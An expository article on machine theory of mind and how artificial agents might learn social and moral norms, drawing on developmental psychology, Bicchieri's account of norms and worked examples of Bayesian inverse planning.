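# Machine theory of mind and the learning of social and moral norms in artificial agents

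## What is a theory of mind, and what does it take to learn a norm?

A theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict or explain their behaviour. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group largely follow, expect of one another and may enforce. People pick up both in childhood, mostly without formal lessons. Computer scientists are now trying to give both to artificial agents, which are programs and robots that take in information about their surroundings and choose actions. Researchers do not yet know how much understanding minds helps children or machines learn norms.

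### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from primatology. In *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether an ape attributes mental states to others. They called a system of such attributions a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a decade of laboratory testing, by showing her thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay behind a box, which in one tape was loaded with cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were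 on the problem with the cement blocks. She also did well on problems without food, pairing a key with a man locked in a cage and a burning wick with a man shivering beside a heater that wasn't working.

Premack and Woodruff thought that the chimpanzee Sarah understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But she might only have completed a familiar sequence from memory, or imagined herself in the cage and picked what she would do there. To test the second possibility, they filmed the problems again with a man she did not care for. Sarah chose good outcomes for her favourite trainer eight times out of eight, but for the other man only two times out of eight. If she had only been imagining herself in the cage, she would have had no reason to treat the two men differently. The memory explanation was harder to rule out, and they conceded that their first experiment could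 not settle the question.

A further difficulty was that the tapes did not require Sarah to attribute a belief that differed from the facts. As Bloom and German (2000) recount in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators saw that one can often predict what somebody will do just by looking at the world. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is searching for food, "she will go to the basket" is a good guess, even if the guesser has no notion of her beliefs. Predictions based on her beliefs differ from predictions based on the facts only when her beliefs are false. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested a remedy along these lines, in which the chimpanzee sees someone turn the key, or sneak the box away, while the man cannot see it.

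Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the story that became standard. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. A child who takes Sally's mistaken belief into account points to the basket, while one who considers only where the chocolate is now points to the box. Further questions check that the child remembers where the chocolate was and where it is now. A test that requires predicting someone's action from their mistaken belief is called a false-belief task. Children tend to pass from about the age of four.

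Research on children advanced quickly with this task, but Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, found no substantial progress in research on apes after twenty years. Apes have since passed some versions of the task.

The false-belief task is a flawed measure of theory of mind, partly because it requires other abilities. A child who understands that beliefs can be false must still follow a story with two characters, remember two locations and grasp that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Bloom and German point out that three-year-olds also fail a similar task that doesn't require reasoning about minds. In that task, a marble sits in a box behind a screen while a second marble, in a copy of the scene in front of the screen, moves from box to basket, and the children are asked where the hidden marble is. The false-belief task also misses abilities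 that younger children already have. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and point to it more often if their parent was absent when it was put there, so they respond to what the parent knows well before they can pass the test. Bloom and German conclude that passing reveals much about a child's or an animal's concepts, but failing need not.

### Beliefs, desires and a room of nine squares

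A man stands at a bus stop at eight in the morning. He wants to be at work by nine, believes that a bus will come at ten past eight, and intends to take it. If today is a holiday and no bus runs, his belief is false, but he will still wait. His intention goes beyond his desire and belief. He could have cycled and arrived just as early, but he settled on the bus and left his bicycle at home.

An onlooker cannot infer these states one at a time from the man's behaviour, since he might be at the stop only to shelter from the rain. Premack and Woodruff had supposed that an ape could attribute purposes to a man without attributing any knowledge to him. Bennett made the general objection that we can infer what someone wants from his actions only by assuming something about what he thinks, and vice versa.

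Psychologists disagree about how people infer what others are thinking. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, distinguishes three positions. According to "theory-theory", children form and revise hypotheses about minds much as a scientist does. According to "simulation theory", people run their own reasoning as if they were in the other's situation. According to modular theories, the brain has a specialised mechanism for the task. Simulation theory is attractive to machine builders because an agent that can plan for itself already has most of the machinery. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about a stranger should start from its own way of thinking.

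Researchers who build artificial agents describe these ideas with a few formal terms, which a small example can illustrate. A robot is in a room of three by three squares, on the middle square of the bottom row. A basket is on the top left square and a box is on the top right square, and one of them contains a chocolate. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, which here means the robot's square and the chocolate's container, so there are 9 × 2 = 18 possible states. The *actions* are single steps up, down, left or right. The *reward* is a number that the robot receives after each action. Every step gives −1, and reaching the chocolate gives a further +10 and ends the episode. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it, and in this room the utility of an outcome is the sum of the rewards. Going straight to the correct container takes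 three steps and yields 10 − 3 = 7. Trying the wrong one first adds two steps along the top row and yields 5.

If the lids are closed, the robot sees into a container only when it stands on that container's square. The room is then *partially observable*, and the robot has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each state it cannot rule out. If *p* is the probability that the chocolate is in the basket, trying the basket first yields 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 2*p* on average, and trying the box first yields 7 − 2*p*. The basket is therefore the better first choice whenever *p* is above one half.

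We can describe Sally's mistake exactly by putting her in the robot's place. She left the chocolate in the basket, so her *p* is close to 1. Anne changed the state, but Sally observed nothing, so *p* stays the same. She walks to the basket and gets 5 instead of 7.

*Bayes' rule* gives the correct change in a belief when an observation does arrive. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

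P(*h*) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and P(*h* | *e*) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(*e*) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses. An onlooker can use the rule to infer what Sally believes. Suppose he starts by giving each container a probability of one half, and then sees her step to the left. He estimates that she would do this with probability 0.6 if she were heading for the basket, since she might go up first instead, and with probability 0.1 if she were heading for the box. His posterior for "Sally thinks it is in the basket" is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86.

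This is *inverse planning*, which means working back from an observed action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it a sensible plan. The arithmetic also supports Bennett's point. The figures 0.6 and 0.1 assume that Sally wants the chocolate. If she wanted to avoid it, they would be swapped, and the same step to the left would lower the posterior to 0.14.

Once Anne can act in the room too, the model is a *Markov game*. Several agents act step by step in a shared environment, each with its own reward, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and all the agents' actions. If Anne gains by keeping the chocolate from Sally, the best move for either depends on what the other will do, and Anne may benefit from considering where Sally thinks Anne would hide it. Modelling what another agent thinks about someone's mind, in this case Anne's own, is *recursive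 theory of mind*. Premack and Woodruff estimated that people can comfortably follow about four steps of this.

An agent can also try to do without any of this by using *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which it learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, with no model of the world or of other agents. If Anne scolds whoever steps on the centre square, and a scolding counts as negative reward, the agent soon learns to walk round that square without needing to represent Anne or what she minds.

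Agents that do represent Anne can do so in two ways. An *explicit model* is a separate representation of another agent's beliefs, desires or policy (its rule for choosing actions), which the modelling agent consults when it acts. For example, the onlooker's 0.86 would be part of an explicit model if it were stored under a label such as "Sally thinks: basket". An *implicit model* is sensitivity to others' mental states that is spread through a learned system, such as a large neural network, with no separate, labelled part.

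Behaviour alone may not show which of these an agent has, or whether it has either. Bennett raised the same worry about Sarah, who might have predicted the man's movements from the scene without thinking about his mind. He answered that talk of beliefs is justified only where a purely behavioural explanation would be far more complicated. With a machine, researchers can also alter the stored 0.86 and see whether the agent acts differently. If the model is implicit, they first have to find where in the system the information is stored, if it is there at all.

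### Conventions, social norms and moral norms

A convention is a shared way of acting that people follow mainly because others do, such as driving on one side of the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating conventions as solutions to coordination games, in which several arrangements would work and each person most wants to match the others.

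Social norms typically apply when people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), compares how different people would rank the four outcomes.

| Outcome | Money for oneself | Ranking if one cares only about the money | Ranking if one follows a norm of cooperation |
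|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | Second | Best |
| I defect, the other cooperates | 4 | Best | Third |
| Both defect | 1 | Third | Second |
| I cooperate, the other defects | 0 | Worst | Worst |

Someone who cares only about the money does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A norm follower does best by matching the other player's choice. The norm therefore turns a conflict into a coordination game, in which what she does depends on what she expects the other player to do.

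Bicchieri bases her definition on that dependence. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if enough people know that it exists and applies there, and prefer to conform to it on condition that they expect enough others to conform (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think one ought to conform (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may apply a *sanction*, a reward for complying or a punishment for not complying. A norm can therefore exist even when hardly anyone follows it, if many people would follow it but doubt that enough others will.

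On this account, counting how often people do something is a poor way to identify norms. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did, so brushing is not a norm. A norm can also exist without any visible behaviour to count. Where people obey the rule against staring at strangers, a newcomer sees nobody staring and has nothing to learn the rule from. Bicchieri takes an extreme case from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the starving Ik of Uganda mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. Later anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's portrait of the Ik, but the example still illustrates how people may go to great lengths to avoid a norm that an observer never sees anyone follow.

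What people do can also differ from what they approve of, and both can differ from what they think others approve of. In the early 1970s, landlords in Oregon all told an interviewer that they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's behaviour often depends on what they believe others think they should do, rather than on their own opinion. A norm that most people privately dislike can survive in this way, because each person assumes that the others follow it out of approval.

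What a machine would have to learn depends on which of several rival definitions of a norm is used. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists where people usually act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. On that definition, an agent that learns from punishment has a good chance of learning a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some norms carry no sanctions and that people often comply when nobody could catch them. Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors require that a significant share of the group hold the relevant normative attitude and that a significant share know this. Bicchieri's definition also includes beliefs about other people's beliefs, which seems to make theory of mind a requirement. But she offers it as a "rational reconstruction", a precise stand-in for a loose everyday concept, and stresses that people often follow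 norms automatically. It remains to be shown whether a group of agents that represent no one's expectations could have norms.

A moral norm concerns harm, fairness or what people owe one another, and people commonly hold that it binds regardless of local custom or authority. According to Bicchieri, expectations about others sustain social norms but need not sustain moral ones. She imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would still tell the truth in a world where he found that people systematically lie. If he would stop, his honesty was conditional on theirs, as with a social norm. If he would continue, it looks more like a moral norm. Men who would answer differently behave alike in ordinary life, so a learner that only watches them cannot tell which kind of norm it is learning.

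### What modelling minds might be good for

The table above gives a reason to doubt the claim that agents that model minds cooperate better. In a coordination game, an agent needs little more than a correct prediction of the other's move. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares only about the money and foresees that the other will cooperate can take 4 instead of 3 by defecting. So a fair test has to separate how well an agent predicts others from what its reward leads it to do with the prediction.

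A second claim is that such agents learn a group's norms better. An agent that can work out what people expect of one another might tell a norm from a shared habit, or recognise a prohibition that nobody breaks. The natural comparison is with an agent that has the same experience but learns only from reward and punishment. The two are most likely to differ in situations where nobody has yet sanctioned anyone.

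The third claim, that modelling minds helps an agent acquire moral values, is the most ambitious. Cuzzolin argues that a machine able to explain why people act as they do, and to predict what they will do in rare situations, would be useful for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), including moral judgement. This gives more reason to expect better-informed judgements than good will, since an agent may understand what someone wants and be indifferent to it, or use that knowledge against them. Sarah, if she did understand what the man she disliked was trying to do, still tended to pick the photographs in which he failed. An agent would have acquired fairness as a moral value only if it kept dividing things fairly after learning that nobody around it did so or expected it to.

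## In what order do children come to understand minds and norms?

Most children understand by age three that people want different things, and by four or five that people can be wrong about the world. They begin to hold others to rules between these two steps, at about three. This order is evidence about what learning a norm requires, because children cannot rely on an ability they do not yet have. The strength of the evidence depends on how accurately tests show when each ability appears, and psychologists still disagree about several of the ages.

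### From differing desires to hidden feelings

In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu gave 75 children, aged from just under three to six and a half, short tasks with toy figures and pictures. Five of the tasks formed a scale, meaning that a child who passed one usually also passed all the easier ones. Of the 75 children, 60 fitted this pattern exactly.

| What the child has to understand | Task | Children who passed |
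|---|---|---|
| People can want different things | The child prefers a biscuit and Mr Jones prefers a carrot. Which will he choose? | 95% |
| People can hold different beliefs | The child guesses that a cat is in the bushes, and Linda thinks it is in the garage. Where will Linda look? | 84% |
| Someone may not know a fact | The child sees a toy dog in a drawer that Polly has never opened. Does Polly know what is inside? | 73% |
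| Someone may believe something false | The child finds a toy pig in a box for sticking plasters. Peter has never looked inside. What does he think it contains? | 59% |
| Someone may feel one thing and show another | A boy hides his hurt at a joke so that nobody calls him a baby. How does he feel, and how does he try to look? | 32% |

The task about Linda's cat is easier than the one about Peter's box because the child does not know where the cat really is. The child can accept that Linda disagrees with her without attributing to Linda a belief she knows is wrong. Studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have found the same order. But children in Beijing tend to understand ignorance before they understand differing beliefs, so upbringing probably influences the sequence somewhat.

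Psychologists have studied false belief far more than the other steps. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies containing 591 test conditions. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. Performance was significantly worse than chance until about 41 months, reached 50% correct at 44 months, and was significantly better than chance from 48 months. The odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) rose by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age, so accuracy rises from 50% at 44 months to about 75% a year later.

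Younger children say with some consistency that the character will look where the object really is, so they are not simply guessing. They are just as likely to make this mistake about their own past beliefs, as when a child who expected crayons in a crayon box, and then found sweets, claims she had thought all along that it held sweets.

If three-year-olds have the concept of belief and fail only because of the task's other demands, some easier version should bring them above chance. Wellman and colleagues found that children did no better or worse, to a significant degree, when the character was a doll rather than a real person, or when the experimenter asked what the character would think, say or do. Children did better if someone moved the object as a deliberate trick, if they helped move it, if the story drew attention to the character's state of mind, or if the object was gone by the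 time of the question. Each of these changes roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, about equally at every age. On these figures, a child of exactly three would be right about a third of the time, and the most helpful single change would raise that to about half, which is no better than guessing.

Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of mind really changes in the preschool years. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes a long-running disagreement about this between empiricists, who think that four-year-olds have acquired a new concept, and nativists, who think that younger children already have it but lack the attention and self-control to use it in the task. A doubling of the odds at every age is compatible with some of the nativist case, since the demands of the task clearly hold children back. But the pooled data include no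 version of the task that three-year-olds reliably pass.

### Do infants already track false beliefs?

The nativist case gained a great deal of support in 2005, when Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 56 infants aged 15 months using a method that required no speech from them. It relied on infants looking longer at events they do not expect. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. In the main condition, the toy then moved to the other box while she could not see it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* recounts that the infants looked longer when she searched the box that now held the toy than when she searched the box where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, more than two years before children can say that someone will act on one.

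The same looking times have less demanding explanations. An infant might have learned that people search where they last saw something, a rule about behaviour that requires no notion of belief. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, found a further reason for caution. When they replaced the actor with a newcomer who had no experience of the scene, 16-month-olds still looked as if the newcomer shared the first person's belief. Unlike adults, these infants did not attach whatever they were tracking to a particular person.

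A second line of evidence came from where toddlers look before somebody acts. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed 25-month-olds a film in which a woman watches a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes and then turns away while the puppet removes the ball altogether. When the woman turned back, 17 of the 20 toddlers looked first towards the box where she would have thought the ball was. Because the ball was gone, they could not have been looking at its real location.

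Other laboratories have been unable to reproduce this result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed first with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then with 78 toddlers aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, also failed, although their team included two of the original researchers and showed the original films to 160 children. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even in scenes where they could predict the woman's reach without considering her beliefs. If toddlers do not anticipate the action at all, their gaze cannot show whether they are thinking about beliefs, so this failure is better evidence of a problem with the films than of a limit in what toddlers understand.

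ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, built a new test that began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance and did not include false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) compared scenes in which an agent knew a fact with scenes in which the agent did not. The looking patterns of 703 adults differed between the two, as predicted, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated goal-directed actions. The team could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

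Some studies still report positive results. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, reported that seven-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, looked differently at an agent with a false belief. But the evidence for an early, nonverbal understanding of false belief is much weaker than it seemed in 2010, so a developmental timetable that relies on it is unreliable. The same doubt applies to machine benchmarks based on infant studies.

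### Helpers, hinderers and rule-breakers

Claims about infants' moral sense have followed a similar course. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had infants watch a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up and a hinderer pushed it down. When offered the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that, before they can speak, people can evaluate others by how they treat third parties.

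One early objection was that the infants were responding to the climber's happy bouncing at the top of the hill after it was helped, rather than to the help itself. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers evidence that infants choose whichever character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the preference for the helper depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal. If that is right, infants' evaluation of the helper already depends on recognising what the climber is trying to do.

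The more serious question is whether the preference exists. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate the result of a puppet version in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. ManyBabies then tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories. Of the 567 infants whose data were usable, about 49% chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) concludes that the preference in the hill scenario is weaker than earlier estimates, appears later, or is absent.

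The original idea may still be right, since the large study tested only one scenario with one measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference for helpers in a different scenario, where a character returned a dropped ball, and with a different measure, looking instead of reaching. Still, an inborn moral compass is not an established fact, so it can't be used to date the start of moral development.

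Toddlers' own behaviour is better evidence. Vaish and Tomasello, in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, review experiments in which children of 14 to 18 months pick up things that an adult has dropped by accident and open cupboards for an adult whose hands are full. They do this much less often when the adult doesn't need help. Reward does not explain all of this. When experimenters gave 20-month-olds rewards for helping and then stopped, the children helped less than others who had never received any. Praise may encourage the first acts of helping, at 13 or 14 months, but it seems to make no difference a few months later. An agent that helped only for rewards would also stop once they ended, but it would never have started without the prospect of one. The unrewarded children helped readily throughout.

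Vaish and Tomasello call this a second-personal morality, because it concerns how one child treats one other person. They doubt that children under three understand norms as agreements that hold for a whole group. The clearest sign of that understanding is that a child objects when someone breaks a rule, even if the child has nothing to gain. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and made a move that broke the rules. Both age groups objected or tried to correct the puppet more often than when it made the same move in a context where it broke no rule. The three-year-olds were more explicit, and some stated the rule.

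These children had learned the game from an adult who told them how to play it. In a 2011 study, Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello left out the instruction. Three-year-olds watched an adult perform an unfamiliar action without mentioning a right or wrong way to do it, and in some conditions without any sign that she was teaching them. They later protested when a puppet did something else, but only if the adult had acted as if she already knew the action, rather than as if she were making it up on the spot. In a 2016 study, Schmidt and other colleagues found that children didn't need even this cue. Three-year-olds who saw a single action inferred that it ought to be done that way, and enforced this rule on a puppet who had never agreed to it.

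So children are quick to assume that there is a norm, and sometimes they invent one, but they do not treat all norms alike. According to Vaish and Tomasello, children of three to six judge that a boy may wear a dress if an adult permits it or his culture accepts it, but that no authority can make it acceptable for him to hit an innocent child. Children also do not always follow the moral norms they know. Three- and four-year-olds say that they and their peers should share equally, yet they usually keep more for themselves when an experimenter hands them something to divide. They share much more evenly if they earned the reward by working together. Children generally do not turn down a windfall division that favours them until they are seven or eight.

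Norm enforcement therefore begins when most children still fail false-belief tasks. Unless new studies restore the evidence that infants understand false belief, recognising a rule and holding others to it cannot require that understanding. Norm learning may still need other parts of theory of mind. Three-year-olds already understand desires, and many understand that people can hold different beliefs or not know something. In the 2011 experiment they inferred a rule from how an adult acted, which involves some understanding of what she was trying to do. The finding is harder to reconcile with a strict reading of Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which requires followers to have expectations about what others think they ought to do. A child who cannot yet say what Sally thinks in a false-belief task probably cannot say what the group thinks of her own conduct. Either such expectations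 can take a simpler form, or three-year-olds enforce rules without having social norms in Bicchieri's full sense.

### When an accident stops being naughty

False belief matters when a child judges someone who did harm by mistake. In the 1930s, Jean Piaget asked children to compare a boy who accidentally broke fifteen cups with one who broke a single cup while stealing jam. Younger children tended to think the first boy was naughtier because he had done more damage. Later studies confirmed that children's judgments shift from outcomes towards intentions, mostly between the ages of four and eight. Tsoi (2018) connects this shift with theory of mind, arguing that children excuse accidents once they can consider another person's beliefs when making a moral judgment.

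In *The Accidental Transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) tested whether understanding false beliefs is linked to moral judgement in 162 children aged three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half. The children heard a story in which a child leaves a cupcake in a paper bag and a classmate who is helping to tidy up throws the bag away, thinking it is rubbish. They also took a standard false-belief task and judged a deliberate transgression. Those who failed the false-belief task were more likely to say that the helpful classmate had meant harm. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed the task were also more willing to punish him.

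Part of this link follows from how the story is designed. A child who does not realise that the boy thought the bag was rubbish will suppose that he threw away a cupcake on purpose, and blaming him for that would be reasonable. She may have the same moral standards as an older child but be mistaken about what happened. However, passing the false-belief task was not enough for children to excuse the boy fully, because they did not commonly credit him with good intentions until they were seven or eight.

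Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) asked whether the remaining change lies in moral thinking itself or only in abilities that serve it, such as theory of mind and self-control. They tested children between four and eight on accidental harms and failed attempts to harm. Intentions first influenced how naughty the children thought someone was, and later how much punishment they thought the person deserved. If children had only become better at working out intentions, the two judgments should have changed together. Cushman and colleagues took the lag as evidence that moral concepts are reorganised as well.

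The ages may still reflect how children were tested. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, points out that the evidence for a preference for outcomes over intentions comes from verbal tasks, in which a child has to follow a story and put a judgment into words. Vaish and Tomasello review studies in which three-year-olds shared more with someone who had benefited them on purpose than with someone who had done so by accident. Children evidently care about intentions in some settings before they can use them to excuse a stranger in a story.

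### What timing and correlation can show about cause

Almost all of children's abilities improve between the ages of three and seven, so two that improve together may be unrelated. Studies that follow the same children over time give better evidence of a connection. Judith Smetana and her colleagues tested 70 American children, aged two and a half to four, three times over a year on theory of mind and on their judgments of offences such as hitting. After controlling for age and earlier scores on the same measures, they found that some moral judgments predicted theory of mind six months later, and that theory of mind predicted some later moral judgments. This suggests that each influences the other, and it counts against the idea that children first come to understand minds and then derive morality from what they have learned. Arguments over toys and hurt feelings may be one way children learn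 about minds.

*Developmental pathways for social understanding* reports that infants who stayed interested in a person's intentional actions at age one did better on false-belief tasks at four. The correlation was −0.38 (negative because the infant measure was loss of attention), and it was the same size after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, spatial skill and self-control. It accounts for about 14% of the variation between children and does not prove cause. It might reflect a direct path from watching people to understanding them, or something the researchers did not measure, such as how much parents talk about feelings. Conversation does seem to matter a great deal. Deaf children whose hearing parents are not fluent signers often pass false-belief tasks years late, whereas deaf children of signing parents pass at the usual age.

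The most direct way to find out whether understanding minds changes children's social behaviour is to teach some children about minds. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues did this in 2015 with three-year-olds who had not yet learned to deceive an opponent in a hiding game. After training on mental states, the children began to lie consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Children trained on physical concepts lied significantly less. Learning about minds caused the children to deceive, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that a theory of mind brings moral values with it.

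### Autism and the claim of mind-blindness

Autism once looked like a natural experiment on the same question. When Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith introduced the Sally and Anne story, a false-belief task, in 1985, 16 of their 20 autistic children failed it. About 85% of younger, typically developing children passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, whose measured mental age was lower than the autistic children's. Baron-Cohen later proposed that autistic people have "mindblindness", an impaired ability to understand that others have beliefs and desires. According to Wellman and colleagues, this hypothesis was appealing because many autistic children reason well about physical objects but still fail the false-belief task, so a general learning difficulty cannot explain their failure.

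The strong form of the claim has not held up well. Some autistic children passed the test even in the first studies, and many more pass when they are older. Francesca Happé estimated in 1995 that autistic children have an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about nine, compared with four for other children, which looks more like delay than absence. Because the test is verbal, a child who understands minds can also fail it because of a language difficulty. In a 2019 review, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued that the classic findings often fail to replicate, that other groups show the same difficulties, and that different tests of theory of mind correlate poorly with one another. Senju and colleagues reported in 2009 that autistic adults who pass spoken tests do not anticipate a mistaken person's action with their eyes, but they used the same kind of film that has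 since given unreliable results.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, made a different objection in 2012, arguing that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual. He called this the "double empathy problem". Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2020 by having adults pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic adults preserved as much detail as chains of non-autistic adults, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study by Crompton's group in 2025 did not find the disadvantage for mixed chains, so the evidence for a specific mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people is uncertain. In both studies, autistic people communicated with each other as well as non-autistic people did, which is difficult to reconcile with a general inability to understand minds.

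The most informative result on norms is James Blair's 1996 finding that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional transgressions, and that those who failed false-belief tasks did so just as well as those who passed. This agrees with evidence that three-year-olds can tell hitting from a breach of custom without being able to reason about mistaken beliefs.

Moran (2011) also found a difference in judgments of accidents, between autistic adults and a comparison group who did equally well on a false-belief task. The comparison group judged accidental harm less wrong than a failed attempt to do harm. The autistic adults did not reliably distinguish the two, because they gave more weight to an accident's bad outcome and less to the innocent intention behind it. They could work out what someone believed when asked, but relied on that belief less when judging how much the person was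 to blame.

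## How can a machine work out beliefs and desires from behaviour?

A machine can use inverse planning to work back from what people do to what they believe and want. In the example of Sally's step to the left, the onlooker simply estimated how likely she would be to take it if she was heading for the basket, and how likely if she was heading for the box. Inverse planning calculates these probabilities from a model of how people choose their actions. If the model is wrong, the inferences are likely to be wrong too.

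### From an action to a desire

The machine starts with a list of hypotheses about the other person, each combining a belief and a desire, and gives each one a prior probability. For every hypothesis, it calculates how likely someone with that belief and desire would be to act as the person did, assuming they plan roughly rationally. It then applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the action likely.

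The planning can only be roughly rational because people make mistakes. If the machine assumed that she always takes the best action, a single slip would rule out the true hypothesis for good. Most researchers therefore use the *softmax* rule:

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β · EU(*a*, *s*))

The expected utility EU(*a*, *s*) is the utility she can expect on average, given what she believes, if she takes action *a* in state *s* and then does the best she can. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the machine divides each value by the total for all the available actions to make the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to take the best action. For any β above zero, she is less likely to make a mistake that loses a lot of utility than one that loses a little.

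Suppose a woman is walking down a street with a noodle stall nearby and a falafel stall one minute further on, both in plain view. Her favourite food is worth 5 to her, the other is worth 3, and each minute of walking subtracts 1. When she reaches the noodle stall, she can stop or walk on. If she prefers falafel, stopping gives her 3 and walking on gives her 5 − 1 = 4. If she prefers noodles, stopping gives her 5 and walking on gives her at most 5 − 2 = 3, because she would have to walk a minute to the falafel stall and a minute back.

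She walks on. With β = 1, someone who prefers falafel does this with probability exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(3)), or 0.73, and someone who prefers noodles does it with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(5)), or 0.12. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that she prefers falafel is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she walks on if she prefers falafel | 0.55 | 0.73 |
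| Probability that she walks on if she prefers noodles | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Posterior probability that she prefers falafel | 0.58 | 0.86 |

At the lower β, she would often walk past food she wanted, so walking past it is weak evidence that she doesn't want it. Setting β too high causes the opposite error, in which the machine treats one absent-minded step as proof of a preference.

### When a wall hides the stall

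Now suppose that a wall hides the falafel stall's pitch and that the seller does not come every day. Going round the wall makes sense only if the woman wants falafel and also thinks the seller is there. To keep the example small, assume that she is either sure the stall is there or sure that it is not. That gives four hypotheses, each with a prior of one quarter. If she prefers falafel but thinks the pitch is empty, she expects to have to come back for noodles, so walking on is worth 3 − 2 = 1. With β = 1:

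| She prefers | She thinks the falafel stall is there | Value of stopping | Value of walking on | Probability that she walks on | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falafel | Yes | 3 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Falafel | No | 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Noodles | Yes | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Noodles | No | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of 0.78 that she prefers falafel. This is lower than the 0.86 in the open street because the onlooker is no longer sure what she believes. The probability that she thinks the stall is there has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.78, so one action has provided evidence about both her preference and her belief.

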